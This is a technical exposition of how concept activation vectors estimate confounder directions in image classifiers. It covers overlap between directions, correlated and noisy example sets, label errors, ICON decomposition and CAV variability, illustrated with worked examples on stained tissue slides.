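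In the running example, the correlation between cancer and the purple cast is 0.96. If a network has limited space, overlapping directions would help it on 784 training images and mislead it on only 16. The evidence from word data is only suggestive here because it comes from an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct every feature, while a classifier just has to predict the class.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied co-occurrence in image classifiers. They trained networks on three sets of computer-generated shapes and measured the cosine similarity between the directions for "red" and "triangle":

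| Training images | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | No positive association |
| Triangles are the only red shapes | Slightly positive |
| Red and triangular always occur together | Nearly as high as between repeated estimates of one concept |

Mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarities, so the direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". The network trained on the second set recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, which suggests that it did not depend on colour, yet "red" had a high TCAV score for that class. These directions were filter CAVs, and if their example sets had the same pairing as the training images, some of the rise in similarity came from how the CAVs were estimated. This is unavoidable in the third set, because the labels "red" and "triangle" apply to exactly the same shapes.

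### The case for the additive model

There are also reasons to expect networks to approximate the additive model. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) derives it from the ability to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. The result applies to linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on only some combinations of yes/no concepts. If these classifiers recognise every concept in every combination, and their predicted probabilities do not depend on which permitted combinations they were trained on, then the activations must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the shifts for different concepts must be orthogonal.

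Large pretrained image networks partly fit this description. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, Uselis and colleagues found that a sum of concept vectors explained about 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the activations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average similarity between shifts for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network, so training appears to reduce overlap.

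But the theorem is little help with a network that needs correcting. Cancer without a purple cast is an unusual combination of familiar features, and a network that relies on the cast fails on such combinations. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that gradient descent can lead to nearly orthogonal directions for independent concepts, but this result is also of limited help here, because a confounder and the class it accompanies are not independent.

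Linearity alone does not imply orthogonality either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two features can have almost the same direction in a linear representation. The vector that represents a feature can even be almost orthogonal to the vector that detects it, which is an extreme case of the difference between patterns and filters. Neither can happen if all these vectors have lengths close to 1.

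### How constant the shift is

Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether a change in a concept shifts a network's activations in the same direction across different kinds of image. They studied ten such changes, including the step from two to three in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres, in 46 image networks. Within each kind of image, they paired pictures from before and after the change by the similarity of their activations. They then measured how well each pair's shift agreed with the average shift of the other pairs.

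The agreement was better than chance in 99.1% of tests within one kind of image, but in only 52.2% of tests across kinds. In a network trained with class labels, the shifts from two to three within each kind had average similarities of 0.45 to 0.59 with that kind's common direction. Across kinds, 8 of 12 comparisons in that network were indistinguishable from chance. In a CLIP network, all 12 were better than chance, but the similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29. The matched pictures differed in other ways too, which would lower all these figures.

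How often directions carried over also depended on the type of concept. Dog-to-horse directions carried over in 99.3% of tests and age directions in 94.6%, but dry-to-wet directions did so in only 18.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that dogs and wrinkles look similar across styles of image, whereas abstract concepts can look quite different from one subject to another. If so, a timestamp or a green box is a better candidate for a single direction than poor image quality, which may appear as blur in one image and glare in another.

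The controlled pairs of Bareeva and colleagues provide a more direct measurement for confounders. The pattern CAV's average similarity to the individual shifts would be 1 if the shifts all had the same direction. In ResNet18, it was 0.82 for the green box, 0.62 for reflections, and 0.41 for both band-aids and pen marks. A similarity of 0.41 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees, so the average shift can poorly describe what a band-aid does to a particular image.

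### Confounders that need several directions

A confounder with more than two values usually needs more than one direction. If slides come from three scanners, their average activations form the corners of a triangle, and describing the differences between them takes two directions. K categories can require K − 1 directions. The values of some features also lie along a curve. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists language models that represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral.

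Even a yes/no confounder can consist of many cues. Gender in a portrait may show in hair, clothing and face shape, and different people show different combinations. Work on text therefore often looks for a subspace rather than a single direction. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) describes the *linear subspace hypothesis* that all the information about a concept lies in some subspace, which may have more than one dimension.

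Removing the difference in averages can leave information about the confounder behind. Suppose a watermark lightens dark backgrounds and darkens light ones, so that it changes one coordinate from 0 to +1 in half of the images and to −1 in the other half. The average shift is zero, so a pattern CAV has no component along this coordinate. But the square of the coordinate is 1 with the watermark and 0 without it, which identifies the watermark every time. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) note that nonlinear predictors can recover concepts from text representations after linear methods have removed them. They search for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, and they adjust how many dimensions it removes.

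Such leftover cues matter less when the correction is applied just before the final layer, because only a linear head follows and it cannot compute a square. If the correction is applied in an earlier layer, the layers after it can combine the remaining cues.

How researchers define a feature can also determine whether it looks linear. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers identified black and white pieces from its activations with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. They conclude that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a particular network, layer, feature and dataset. Successfully using a linear direction for a timestamp in one network is therefore weak evidence that one will work for band-aids in another.

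### Orthogonality and the choice of inner product

Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on how one measures angles, and a network's outputs do not settle this. Suppose an invertible matrix A transforms the activations to Az, and the weights w of the next layer change to (A⁻¹)ᵀw to compensate. Every output stays the same, but the dot product of the two features' directions changes from u · v to

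(Au) · (Av) = uᵀMv, with M = AᵀA

If two directions are not parallel, some choice of A makes them orthogonal. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) therefore treats overlap as depending on the *metric*, the rule for measuring lengths and angles.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed the *causal inner product*, a metric for language models under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the metric's matrix M as the inverse covariance of the vectors the model uses to score possible next words.

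The evidence that this metric reveals meaningful structure is disputed. Lee and colleagues report later findings that random concepts are also nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces, and that rescaling by the inverse covariance can produce the same effect. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply to this line of work, argues that the observed orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Park and colleagues' theory also covers only the last layer of a language model.

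A different metric can still change the result of a correction. Suppose that in the toy latent space the network's true direction for the colour cast is (0.6, 0.8), while cancer remains at (1, 0). A purple slide with c = 3 and a colour cast of strength 2 has activations (3, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (4.2, 1.6). Ordinary projection leaves (1.92, −1.44), although the same tissue without the colour cast would have activations (3, 0). Projection with the metric M instead gives

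z − v(vᵀMz)/(vᵀMv)

If M makes u and v orthogonal, the result is (3, 0), which has no colour cast and keeps all the evidence of cancer. But choosing such a metric requires knowing u, or making an assumption in place of that knowledge.

### Overlap in the network and overlap in the estimate

Under the additive model, the difference between the average activations of two example sets is

μ₁ − μ₀ = v + (c̄₁ − c̄₀)u + (ε̄₁ − ε̄₀)

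where the bars denote averages within each set. The last two terms are errors of the estimate. They disappear if the sets contain the same average amount of the causal feature and are large enough for other differences to cancel. Any overlap between v and u remains, however many examples there are, because it is part of the network.

Both kinds of overlap can produce the same CAV. In both cases in the table, the projection uses the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the purple and pink slides contain the same tissue.

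| | Overlap only in the estimate | Overlap only in the network |
|---|---|---|
| True direction of the colour cast | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Purple slide before projection | (3, 2) | (4.2, 1.6) |
| Purple slide after projection | (0.96, −0.72) | (1.92, −1.44) |
| Pink slide before projection | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Pink slide after projection | (1.92, −1.44) | (1.92, −1.44) |

If the estimated colour direction is wrong, the purple and pink slides still differ after projection, so the colour cast still affects the network. If the estimate is right but the network's directions for colour and cancer overlap, projection makes the two slides identical but also removes some evidence of cancer from both. Better examples can improve the estimate, but they can't fix the overlap, which requires retraining the network or using a correction that accounts for the causal feature's direction.

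Bareeva and colleagues' networks show signs of both. When they estimated the green box's direction in ResNet18 from ordinary training images instead of controlled pairs, its average similarity to the individual shifts fell from 0.82 to 0.56. If the shifts have similar lengths, the ratio implies a cosine similarity of about 0.68 between the ordinary estimate and the average shift. In EfficientNet-B0, the same change made almost no difference for the green box (0.86 and 0.85). For band-aids, however, the value fell from 0.45 to −0.08, so the direction from ordinary images was almost unrelated to the effect of adding a band-aid. Part of that gap could arise because pasted band-aids may not affect the network exactly as real ones do.

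## Example sets in which the confounder and the causal features are correlated

Ordinary training images have a systematic problem as example sets: those with the confounder also tend to contain more of the causal feature, or less of it. If the sets are large and all other differences between them cancel, the additive model's formula for the difference of means reduces to

μ₁ − μ₀ = v + Δu, with Δ = c̄₁ − c̄₀

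Here Δ is how much more of the causal feature the examples with the confounder contain, on average, than the examples without it. Adding more examples of the same kind makes the estimate of v + Δu more precise but doesn't bring it closer to v.

### The size of the error

In the running example, let c be 1 for a slide with cancer and 0 for a healthy one. Cancer is present in 392 of the 400 purple slides and in 8 of the 400 pink ones, so Δ = 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If v and u are orthogonal, the angle between the estimate and the true direction is

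arctan(|Δ| ‖u‖ / ‖v‖)

If v and u are equally long, the angle is about 44 degrees, so the pattern CAV is almost as close to the cancer direction as to the colour-cast direction. If cancer shifts the activations twice as far as the colour cast does, the angle grows to 62 degrees.

Suppose cancer shifts the activations by (1, 0) and the colour cast shifts them by (0, 1), so healthy pink slides are at (0, 0) and purple cancer slides are at (1, 1). The estimated direction is (0.69, 0.72). Projection subtracts the component along this direction, which moves the purple cancer slides to (0.02, −0.02). This would remove nearly all of the difference between them and the healthy pink slides, the two largest groups.

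The error can also point the other way. Delzer and Bender also built an asymmetric version of most of their datasets, where half of class A has the confounder but only 2% of class B does. The groups A−, A+, B− and B+ then make up 25%, 25%, 49% and 1% of the data. With the tissue slides, 1 in 26 purple slides shows cancer, compared with 49 in 74 pink ones, so Δ is about −0.62 and the estimate tilts about 32 degrees away from cancer. Projection would move a pink cancer slide from (1, 0) to (0.72, 0.45), which removes over a quarter of the evidence of cancer and adds a colour cast.

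The follicle dataset contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a network has to classify as primordial or growing. The valid criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, a correlation that nobody introduced on purpose.

| Example sets, both classes pooled | Class B among examples with the confounder | Class B among examples without it | Δ | Tilt if v and u are orthogonal and equally long |
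|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, symmetric | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 44° |
| Tissue slides, asymmetric | 4% | 66% | −0.62 | 32° |
| Follicles (confounder: large size) | 75% | 13% | 0.62 | 32° |

The correlation coefficient can understate the problem, because Δ equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations of c and q. Suppose two classes are equally large and a watermark appears in 1% of all images, all of them in class B. The correlation between watermark and class is only 0.10. But every image with the watermark belongs to class B, compared with just under half of the others, so Δ is 0.51 and the tilt is 27 degrees.

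Filter CAVs have a related problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) contains a proof that, under certain conditions, a widest-margin classifier for a concept also gives weight to the features of the main task that accompany it. How much weight depends on the noise. In the symmetric example with v and u of length 1 and noise of variance σ² in every direction, linear regression without a penalty gives weights in the ratio

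colour : cancer = 1/σ² : 0.96/(σ² + 0.0196)

The number 0.0196 is 0.98 × 0.02, the variance of c within each set due to the few exceptions. The classifier suppresses this variation as a distractor. With little noise (σ² = 0.01), the filter is therefore only 18 degrees from the true direction. The angle grows to 39 degrees at σ² = 0.1 and 43 degrees at σ² = 1, which is hardly better than the pattern CAV.

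### Taking all examples from one class

The standard remedy is to compare only examples with the same class label. Anders and colleagues did this in a two-dimensional illustration of their correction methods, where only class A contained the confounder. They looked for the vector that, when added to the clean examples, minimises the average squared distance between each shifted example and each example with the confounder. The solution is the mean of the class A examples with the confounder minus the mean of the clean class A examples. Delzer and Bender state the rule more generally, for both filters and patterns. They warn that if the classes are pooled, the pattern CAV points along a "superposition" of confounding and causal concepts.

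In the running example, neither set of healthy slides contains cancer, so Δ = 0, but only 8 purple slides remain to represent the colour cast. The rule is much less limiting in the asymmetric version, because class A has 200 slides of each colour.

Selecting or weighting examples can separate v from u only if at least one class contains examples both with and without the confounder. If every cancer slide were purple and every healthy slide pink, Δ would be 1 and no selection or weighting could separate them. A confounder that occurs in only one class is less of a problem, as long as some examples in that class lack it.

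The rule holds the class label constant, but the causal feature can still vary within a class. A chest drain lets a collapsed lung expand again, so X-rays with a drain may show smaller pneumothoraces than X-rays without one. Comparing the two within the pneumothorax class would then give a negative Δ, and the direction for "drain" would partly encode lower severity. Delzer and Bender therefore also require both sets to be representative of the chosen class. v + Δu equals v only if the sets have the same average amount of every causal feature.

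Primordial follicles are the better class for the example sets. They have a single layer of cells by definition, so comparing the 155 large ones with the 776 small ones holds the causal feature nearly constant. Growing follicles can have different numbers of layers, and the large ones may well have more. The primordial class also has more examples in its smaller set (155, compared with 117 for growing follicles).

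A direction computed from one class may still be wrong for another, because a purple cast might affect the activations differently in healthy and cancerous tissue. Controlled pairs avoid unequal sets, and researchers can make them for every class.

### Wrong labels

All these calculations assume that the confounder labels are correct. Suppose a share α of the examples labelled "present" actually lack the confounder, and a share β of those labelled "absent" actually have it. If the errors are unrelated to the causal feature and Δ is zero, the difference of means becomes

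(1 − α)v − βv = (1 − α − β)v

Label errors shorten the confounder's contribution to the estimate without changing its direction. Scaling the estimate to length 1 restores the length but enlarges every other error in proportion. For example, with a remaining imbalance of Δ = 0.1, the estimate tilts by about 6 degrees if the labels are correct and 11 degrees if label errors halve the confounder's contribution.

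When the confounder is rare within the chosen class, false positives weaken the signal far more than omissions do. Class A of the running example has 8 purple and 392 pink slides. If someone labels 8 of the pink slides as purple, an error rate of 2%, half of the "purple" set is wrong and the signal shrinks to 0.5v. If they overlook 4 of the 8 purple slides instead, the signal is still 0.99v, although it is computed from half as many purple examples.

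Labelling errors that depend on the causal feature also change the direction. Suppose the 8 mislabelled pink slides looked purple because of densely packed cells, which the network treats as a sign of cancer, and c is 0.5 higher for them than for the other healthy slides. The difference of means is then 0.5v + 0.25u, a tilt of 27 degrees. Automatic labels may contain such errors. Delzer and Bender obtained their labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heat maps of the image regions that influenced the network's decision. That decision, and therefore the clusters, can depend on the causal feature as well as the confounder.

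Wrong class labels undermine the same-class rule in a similar way. If 1% of the 392 purple cancer slides are mislabeled "healthy", 4 of them join the 8 purple slides in class A. A third of that set then shows cancer, which gives a Δ of 0.33 and a tilt of 18 degrees. Delzer and Bender note that the labels of CelebA, the celebrity photographs used in two of their datasets, are known to be inconsistent and partly wrong.

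### Entangled directions and the choice of contrasting images

Nicolson and colleagues give a formal definition of an entangled CAV. The CAV v₁ of one concept is entangled with a second concept if

z⁺ · v₁ > z⁻ · v₁

for every activation z⁺ of an image with the second concept and every activation z⁻ of an image without it. A single exception is enough to violate this condition, so it is too strict to serve as a practical test. The additive model shows what lies behind it. Along the direction v + Δu, each unit of the causal feature raises an image's coordinate by

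(v + Δu) · u = v · u + Δ‖u‖²

The first term is overlap in the network and the second comes from the example sets.

To look for entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues computed 30 CAVs for each concept, each with a different set of random images as the contrast. They averaged the cosine similarities between CAVs for every pair of concepts, leaving out pairs of CAVs that used the same random set, and displayed the averages as a matrix. A concept's average similarity with itself shows how reproducible its direction is and provides a reference for the other values.

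In the matrix for a ResNet50 trained on everyday photographs, the concepts most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The similarity to "hedge" exposed a flaw in the hedge examples, many of which showed a hedge beside a path or road. In the notation above, Δ was positive for roads. Using pictures of hedges in other places would reduce Δ.

They also plotted the coordinates of different images along the same CAV, using the networks trained on computer-generated shapes. When colour and shape were independent, pictures of triangles had about the same coordinates along the "red" direction as random pictures. When only triangles could be red, the triangles had higher coordinates than the random pictures. Such a plot can reveal entanglement with any concept that has labelled images, and it doesn't require computing a second direction.

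The contrasting images matter as much as the images of the concept. For example, using random images as the contrast can by itself produce negative similarities between the vectors for mutually exclusive colours. Nicolson and colleagues attribute these similarities to the way the network encodes the colours. Suppose a network represents K equally common colours by orthogonal vectors of equal length. Random images contain every colour, so subtracting their mean from the mean for "red" leaves a negative amount of each other colour. The cosine similarity between any two of these differences is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues also found weaker negative similarities with six colours than with three, although they used classifier weights rather than differences of means.

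A medical example shows the effect of a shared contrast set. The example uses a ResNet50 trained to recognise melanoma and CAVs for clinical signs such as regular and irregular vascular structures, with 70 images per concept. With random skin images as the contrast, the classifiers for these signs were only 50% to 65% accurate. With images in which an expert had marked the sign as absent, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but signs with opposite meanings often had the most similar directions. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures and a zero or negative similarity with all the others.

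Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the opposite signs used the same "absent" images for comparison. The geometry supports this explanation. If the average activations for "regular", "irregular" and "absent" are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the differences from "absent" to the other two have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Both directions therefore partly represent the presence of any vascular structure. Contrasting regular with irregular structures directly would remove this shared part. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither version of the clinical CAVs could support a meaningful TCAV score.

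The classifiers separated the possible confounders in these images (rulers, dark corners and dark borders) more easily, with accuracies of 80% to 90%. But the direction for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifiers more accurate, which suggests that the position of the borders in the examples had biased the CAVs. The direction's response was still uneven after this change, so the network's representation probably contributed too.

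They advise checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, computing CAVs in several layers, and considering entanglement as a possible explanation for a high TCAV score. The similarity check only covers concepts for which someone has collected examples, so a similarity matrix without an entry for "road" would not have revealed the problem with the hedges.

### Scores for artifacts that a network has never seen

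In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested how correlated examples affect an audit that checks whether a trained network relies on confounders. The audit uses a separate set of labelled images, whose correlations can differ from those in the training data.

They started with the skin lesion photographs of ISIC2019 and removed those with a visible microscope lens, which left 24,536. They inserted an artificial lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a VGG16 network on each of the ten versions. The networks relied on the lens more as it became more common in the melanoma images. At 90%, the network's accuracy (averaged over the classes) was 7 points higher on images with this pairing of lens and melanoma than on images without the lens.

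The audit covered nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes, and Rane and colleagues compared four ways to score them:

- A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a concept from the activations. Its score is its accuracy beyond chance.
- The filter CAV score is the distance of the TCAV score from the neutral value of 0.5.
- The pattern CAV score is calculated in the same way, but with a difference of means as the direction.
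- ICON, their own method, measures how much of the variance in the activations each concept explains when the others are taken into account.

They divided each score by the total for all 18 variables, so an equal split would give each one 5.6%.

The first test audited the network trained without the lens, using images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The score in the last two layers should be about zero. The probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%. Both CAV scores fluctuated but were always high, while ICON's stayed below 1%.

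The second test used a network trained on data in which 40% of melanoma images contained the lens. Rane and colleagues added a timestamp, which appeared in no training set, to some of the audit images that contained the lens. The correlation between the two artifacts ranged from 0.32 to 0.95. The pattern CAV's score for the timestamp was about 9%, while the filter CAV's varied from 0.5% to 11% across sets of audit images. ICON's score was again below 1%.

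The formula v + Δu helps to explain why the pattern CAV's score was high even at low correlations. All the images with a lens showed melanomas. The reported correlations imply that melanomas made up less than a quarter of the data, so Δ was above 0.75 in every version of the first test. The sensitivity of the melanoma score along the estimated direction is

∇h · (v + Δu) = ∇h · v + Δ(∇h · u)

If the network ignores the lens, the first term is zero and the sign depends only on the network's response to melanoma. The TCAV score counts only signs, so even a small positive Δ would have distorted it.

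Pattern CAVs therefore do not protect against correlated concepts, although they resist unrelated distractors. Like filters, they are computed separately for each concept, as Erogullari and colleagues point out about their "beard" and "necktie" directions.

These tests assume that a network trained only on images without a lens does not respond to one. Such a network cannot have learned to associate the lens with melanoma, but it might still respond to the dark circular border if that resembles something it has learned. Comparing its outputs for the same images with and without the lens would show whether it does. ICON's results suggest that the response was small, because the lens was detectable in the clean network's early layers but barely detectable in the later ones.

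### How ICON divides variance among concepts

ICON stands for Independent Canonical Concepts. Let each row of the matrix Z hold one image's activations, and let the columns of C hold the concept labels and the class label, all scaled to the same variance. The first step, a technique called partial least squares, finds the weights a and d that maximise

cov(Za, Cd), with ‖a‖ = ‖d‖ = 1

The method finds a combination of activations and a combination of labels that vary together as strongly as possible. It then subtracts what this pair accounts for and repeats the search until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

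The second step divides the variance of each combination of activations among the original labels. The method adds the labels to a regression one at a time, starting with the one with the largest squared weight in d. Each label gets credit only for the variance that the earlier labels did not explain. Each concept's share is the sum of its credits divided by the layer's total variance. The method reports the remainder as unexplained, so all the shares sum to 1.

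Variance that two correlated labels could both explain therefore goes to the higher-ranked label. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot determine which label should receive it, and that their rule is a convention chosen to reduce false alarms. In the running example, cancer and colour have a correlation of 0.96. If a combination of activations responds only to colour, and colour is ranked first, colour correctly receives all of the variance. If cancer were ranked first, cancer would receive 92% (0.96²) and colour 8%. The covariances that determine the ranking are in the ratio 1 to 0.96, so a little noise could reverse it.

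The rule can also hide a confounder. Suppose the activations respond equally to cancer and colour. Whichever is ranked first receives 98% of the variance and the other 2%. Averaging over both orders, as in the *Shapley value* from game theory, would give each 50%. Counting only the variance that the other cannot explain would give each 2%. If cancer came first, an auditor could judge the network sound even though it relies heavily on colour.

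Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images for which they knew each concept's true share of variance. They supplied 30 concepts at a time from a pool of 100. Only 15 of the 100 affected the images, and another 60 were each correlated with one of those 15, at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. They measured error on a scale from 0 (all shares correct) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the two hidden layers they examined, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. CAV and probe scores are not shares of variance, so part of their error reflects the difference in scale. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the probe's score for irrelevant concepts grew at least eightfold, while ICON's grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

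These correlations are much weaker than the 0.96 of the running example. The skin tests did include correlations of up to 0.95, but in those cases the network had never learned one of the two correlated features. Neither experiment tests the hardest case, in which a network relies on two features that nearly always occur together.

An application to brain scans gives some independent support. Rane and colleagues trained a network that identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex, whereas the probe also gave high scores to body mass index and a history of addiction. When they trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, as expected if the first network had relied mostly on sex.

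Like CAVs, ICON detects only linear relationships, and it can't discover a confounder that nobody has labelled. A large share of unexplained variance is a warning that concepts may be missing or nonlinear, but it doesn't show which. In the hidden layers of the skin networks this share was about 80% or more, so the percentages in the two tests describe only the roughly 20% or less that the 18 variables explained. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming any suspected confounder with a targeted experiment. They have not yet tested whether the directions given by ICON's intermediate weights a are suitable for changing a network's behaviour.

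## Random error when there are few examples

In the running example, taking all examples from the healthy class leaves only 8 purple slides. The average of 8 images differs by chance from the average of all the images they represent. Unlike the error from correlated features, this random error shrinks as the number of examples grows.

### The sampling error of a difference of means

Suppose a confounder shifts the activations by v, a vector of length s, and all other variation is independent noise with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The mean of n₁ examples with the confounder then has an error with variance σ²/n₁ in each dimension. The mean of n₀ examples without it has an error with variance σ²/n₀. Subtracting one mean from the other adds these variances, and summing over all dimensions gives the expected squared length of the total error e:

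E‖e‖² = σ²d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

In a space with many dimensions, e is almost perpendicular to v. By Pythagoras' theorem, the estimate v + e then has a squared length of about s² + E‖e‖², so its cosine similarity with the true direction is roughly

cos ≈ s / √(s² + σ²d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

Take d = 512, the number of channels in the last layers of ResNet18, with σ = 1 and s = 4. A confounder of this size is easy to detect. Along the true direction, images with it lie four standard deviations from images without it, which gives an AUC of 0.998. The direction is much harder to estimate:

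| Purple slides | Pink slides | Cosine with the true direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.33 | 71° |
| 8 | 392 | 0.44 | 64° |
| 8 | Unlimited | 0.45 | 63° |
| 100 | 392 | 0.84 | 32° |
| 210 | 392 | 0.90 | 26° |

With 8 purple and 392 pink slides, the purple ones cause 98% of the error variance, so collecting more pink slides barely helps. The direction estimated from these slides is 64 degrees off, yet it would still distinguish new purple slides from pink ones with an AUC of about 0.90, so good separation is again poor evidence that the direction is accurate.

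The formula assumes that the examples are independent, but slides from the same patient resemble each other. If the eight purple slides came from two patients, four from each, and differences between patients accounted for half of the variance, they would count as only 3.2 independent slides, and the cosine would drop to 0.30.

Random error also makes the estimate too long. Its typical length is 9.0 with 8 purple slides and 4.7 with 100, although the true shift has length 4. This may explain a result in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which tested adding directions to a language model's activations to give it traits such as a vegan persona. With more examples, the difference between the two sets' activations shrank, but the steering improved. A large difference between two small sets is therefore weak evidence of a strong confounder.

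Controlled pairs need far fewer examples, because both images in a pair show the same bird or lesion and most of the noise cancels. Only the variation in the shift itself remains. If all shifts have the same length and an average cosine similarity a with their mean direction, then n pairs give an estimate whose cosine with that mean direction is about

a / √(a² + (1 − a²)/n)

In ResNet18, Bareeva and colleagues measured an *a* of 0.82 for the green box and 0.41 for band-aids. Eight pairs would then give a cosine of about 0.97 for the green box and 0.79 for band-aids.

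### Noise that is spread over many dimensions

If the estimated direction has cosine ρ with the true one, projecting it out removes a fraction ρ² of the confounder's shift along the true direction. That is only 20% of the colour cast with 8 purple and 392 pink slides, and 71% with 100 purple slides.

The correction would still look complete on the slides used to compute it, because the estimate is the difference between the two sets' means, and removing its direction makes those means identical. The remaining 80% of the colour cast would show up only on new purple slides.

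The same noise does little damage to causal features. Along any fixed direction, the error has a standard deviation of σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), which is 0.36 in this example, while the estimate has a length of about 9. The estimate's typical cosine with a causal direction orthogonal to v is therefore 0.04, so projection removes less than 0.2% of the evidence along that direction. When the noise is spread evenly across directions, a small example set mostly leads to too little correction. The network can still recognise cancer, but it also still responds to the colour cast.

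### Chance imbalance in a causal feature

The healthy slides may also differ in features that matter for the diagnosis, such as how densely the cells are packed. Even if such a feature is unrelated to the colour cast among healthy slides, the eight purple ones may contain too much or too little of it by chance. The imbalance Δ then has an average of zero over many draws and a standard error of

√(var(c)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

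For a yes/no feature present in half of the class, var(c) is 0.25. The standard error of Δ is then 0.18 with 8 purple and 392 pink slides, and 0.06 with 100 purple slides.

Chance imbalance tilts the estimate towards or away from the causal feature, as systematic correlation does. If the feature and the confounder shift the activations equally far, an imbalance of Δ = 0.18 tilts the estimate v + Δu by 10 degrees. In 29% of draws, at least six of the eight purple slides have the feature or at least six lack it. If exactly half of the pink slides have it, such a draw gives an imbalance of at least 0.25 in either direction and a tilt of at least 14 degrees.

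Noise in the other dimensions dilutes this tilt. In the 512-dimensional example, the imbalance raises the estimate's typical cosine with the causal direction from 0.04 to 0.09, so projection would still remove less than 1% of the evidence. The loss becomes serious when the causal feature affects the activations much more than the confounder does.

Small sets can also miss part of a class. A subtype that makes up 10% of healthy slides has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of being absent from a sample of eight. In another 19% of samples, it accounts for at least two of the eight slides, more than double its proper share. It takes 29 slides to bring the risk of missing it below 5%. A missing subtype matters most if the colour cast affects its activations differently, because the estimate then contains no information about that effect.

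### When activations vary most along class-relevant directions

Real activations do not vary equally in every direction. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, give the general formula for the covariance of a difference of means:

Cov(μ̂₁ − μ̂₀) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the means of the two example sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the activations with and without the confounder. The random error is therefore largest in the directions where the activations vary most.

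This changes the conclusion about damage if those directions carry evidence for the class. They plausibly often do, because training favours amplifying differences between classes, and examples within a class can differ in how clearly they show its features. Suppose the variance along one causal direction is 100 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. With 8 purple and 392 pink slides, projection would then remove an average of about 11% of the evidence along that direction, compared with less than 0.2% before, and in one draw out of twenty it would remove more than a third. It would also leave most of the colour cast in place.

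A researcher can check for this problem before correcting for the confounder. If g is the gradient of the class score and C is the covariance of the estimated direction, the score's sensitivity to that direction has variance gᵀCg. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) uses this variance to judge how certain the sensitivity is for each image. Eight slides are too few to estimate Σ₁ well, but the 392 pink slides can provide a substitute if the colour cast does not change how much the activations vary.

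### Stability and the number of random examples

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how a CAV depends on the random images that represent the absence of a concept. They consider n examples of the concept and N random examples, and let N grow. Their main theorem concerns filter CAVs from logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. It makes four assumptions:

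- The random examples surround the mean of the concept examples in latent space, so some of them lie beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant term falls at a steady rate as random examples outnumber concept examples.
- The weight vector converges to a fixed limit.
- Extremely large activations are sufficiently rare, which is always true if the activations are bounded.

Under these conditions, the weight vector's deviation from its limit, multiplied by √N, approaches a normal distribution. With a further technical condition, the weight vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N. The theorem assumes that the direction converges and establishes how fast. For a difference of means, the vector's total variance is exactly the total variance of the random examples' activations divided by N.

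Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, tables of personal data, film reviews and models that combine images with text. They varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs for each value, and repeated the procedure ten times. To each set of results they fitted a curve of the form a/N + b, where b is variability that more random examples do not remove. Their fits for an early layer of ResNet50, averaged over three visual patterns (striped, zigzagged and dotted), imply these values:

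| Method | Variability at N = 10 | Variability at N = 300 | Constant b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

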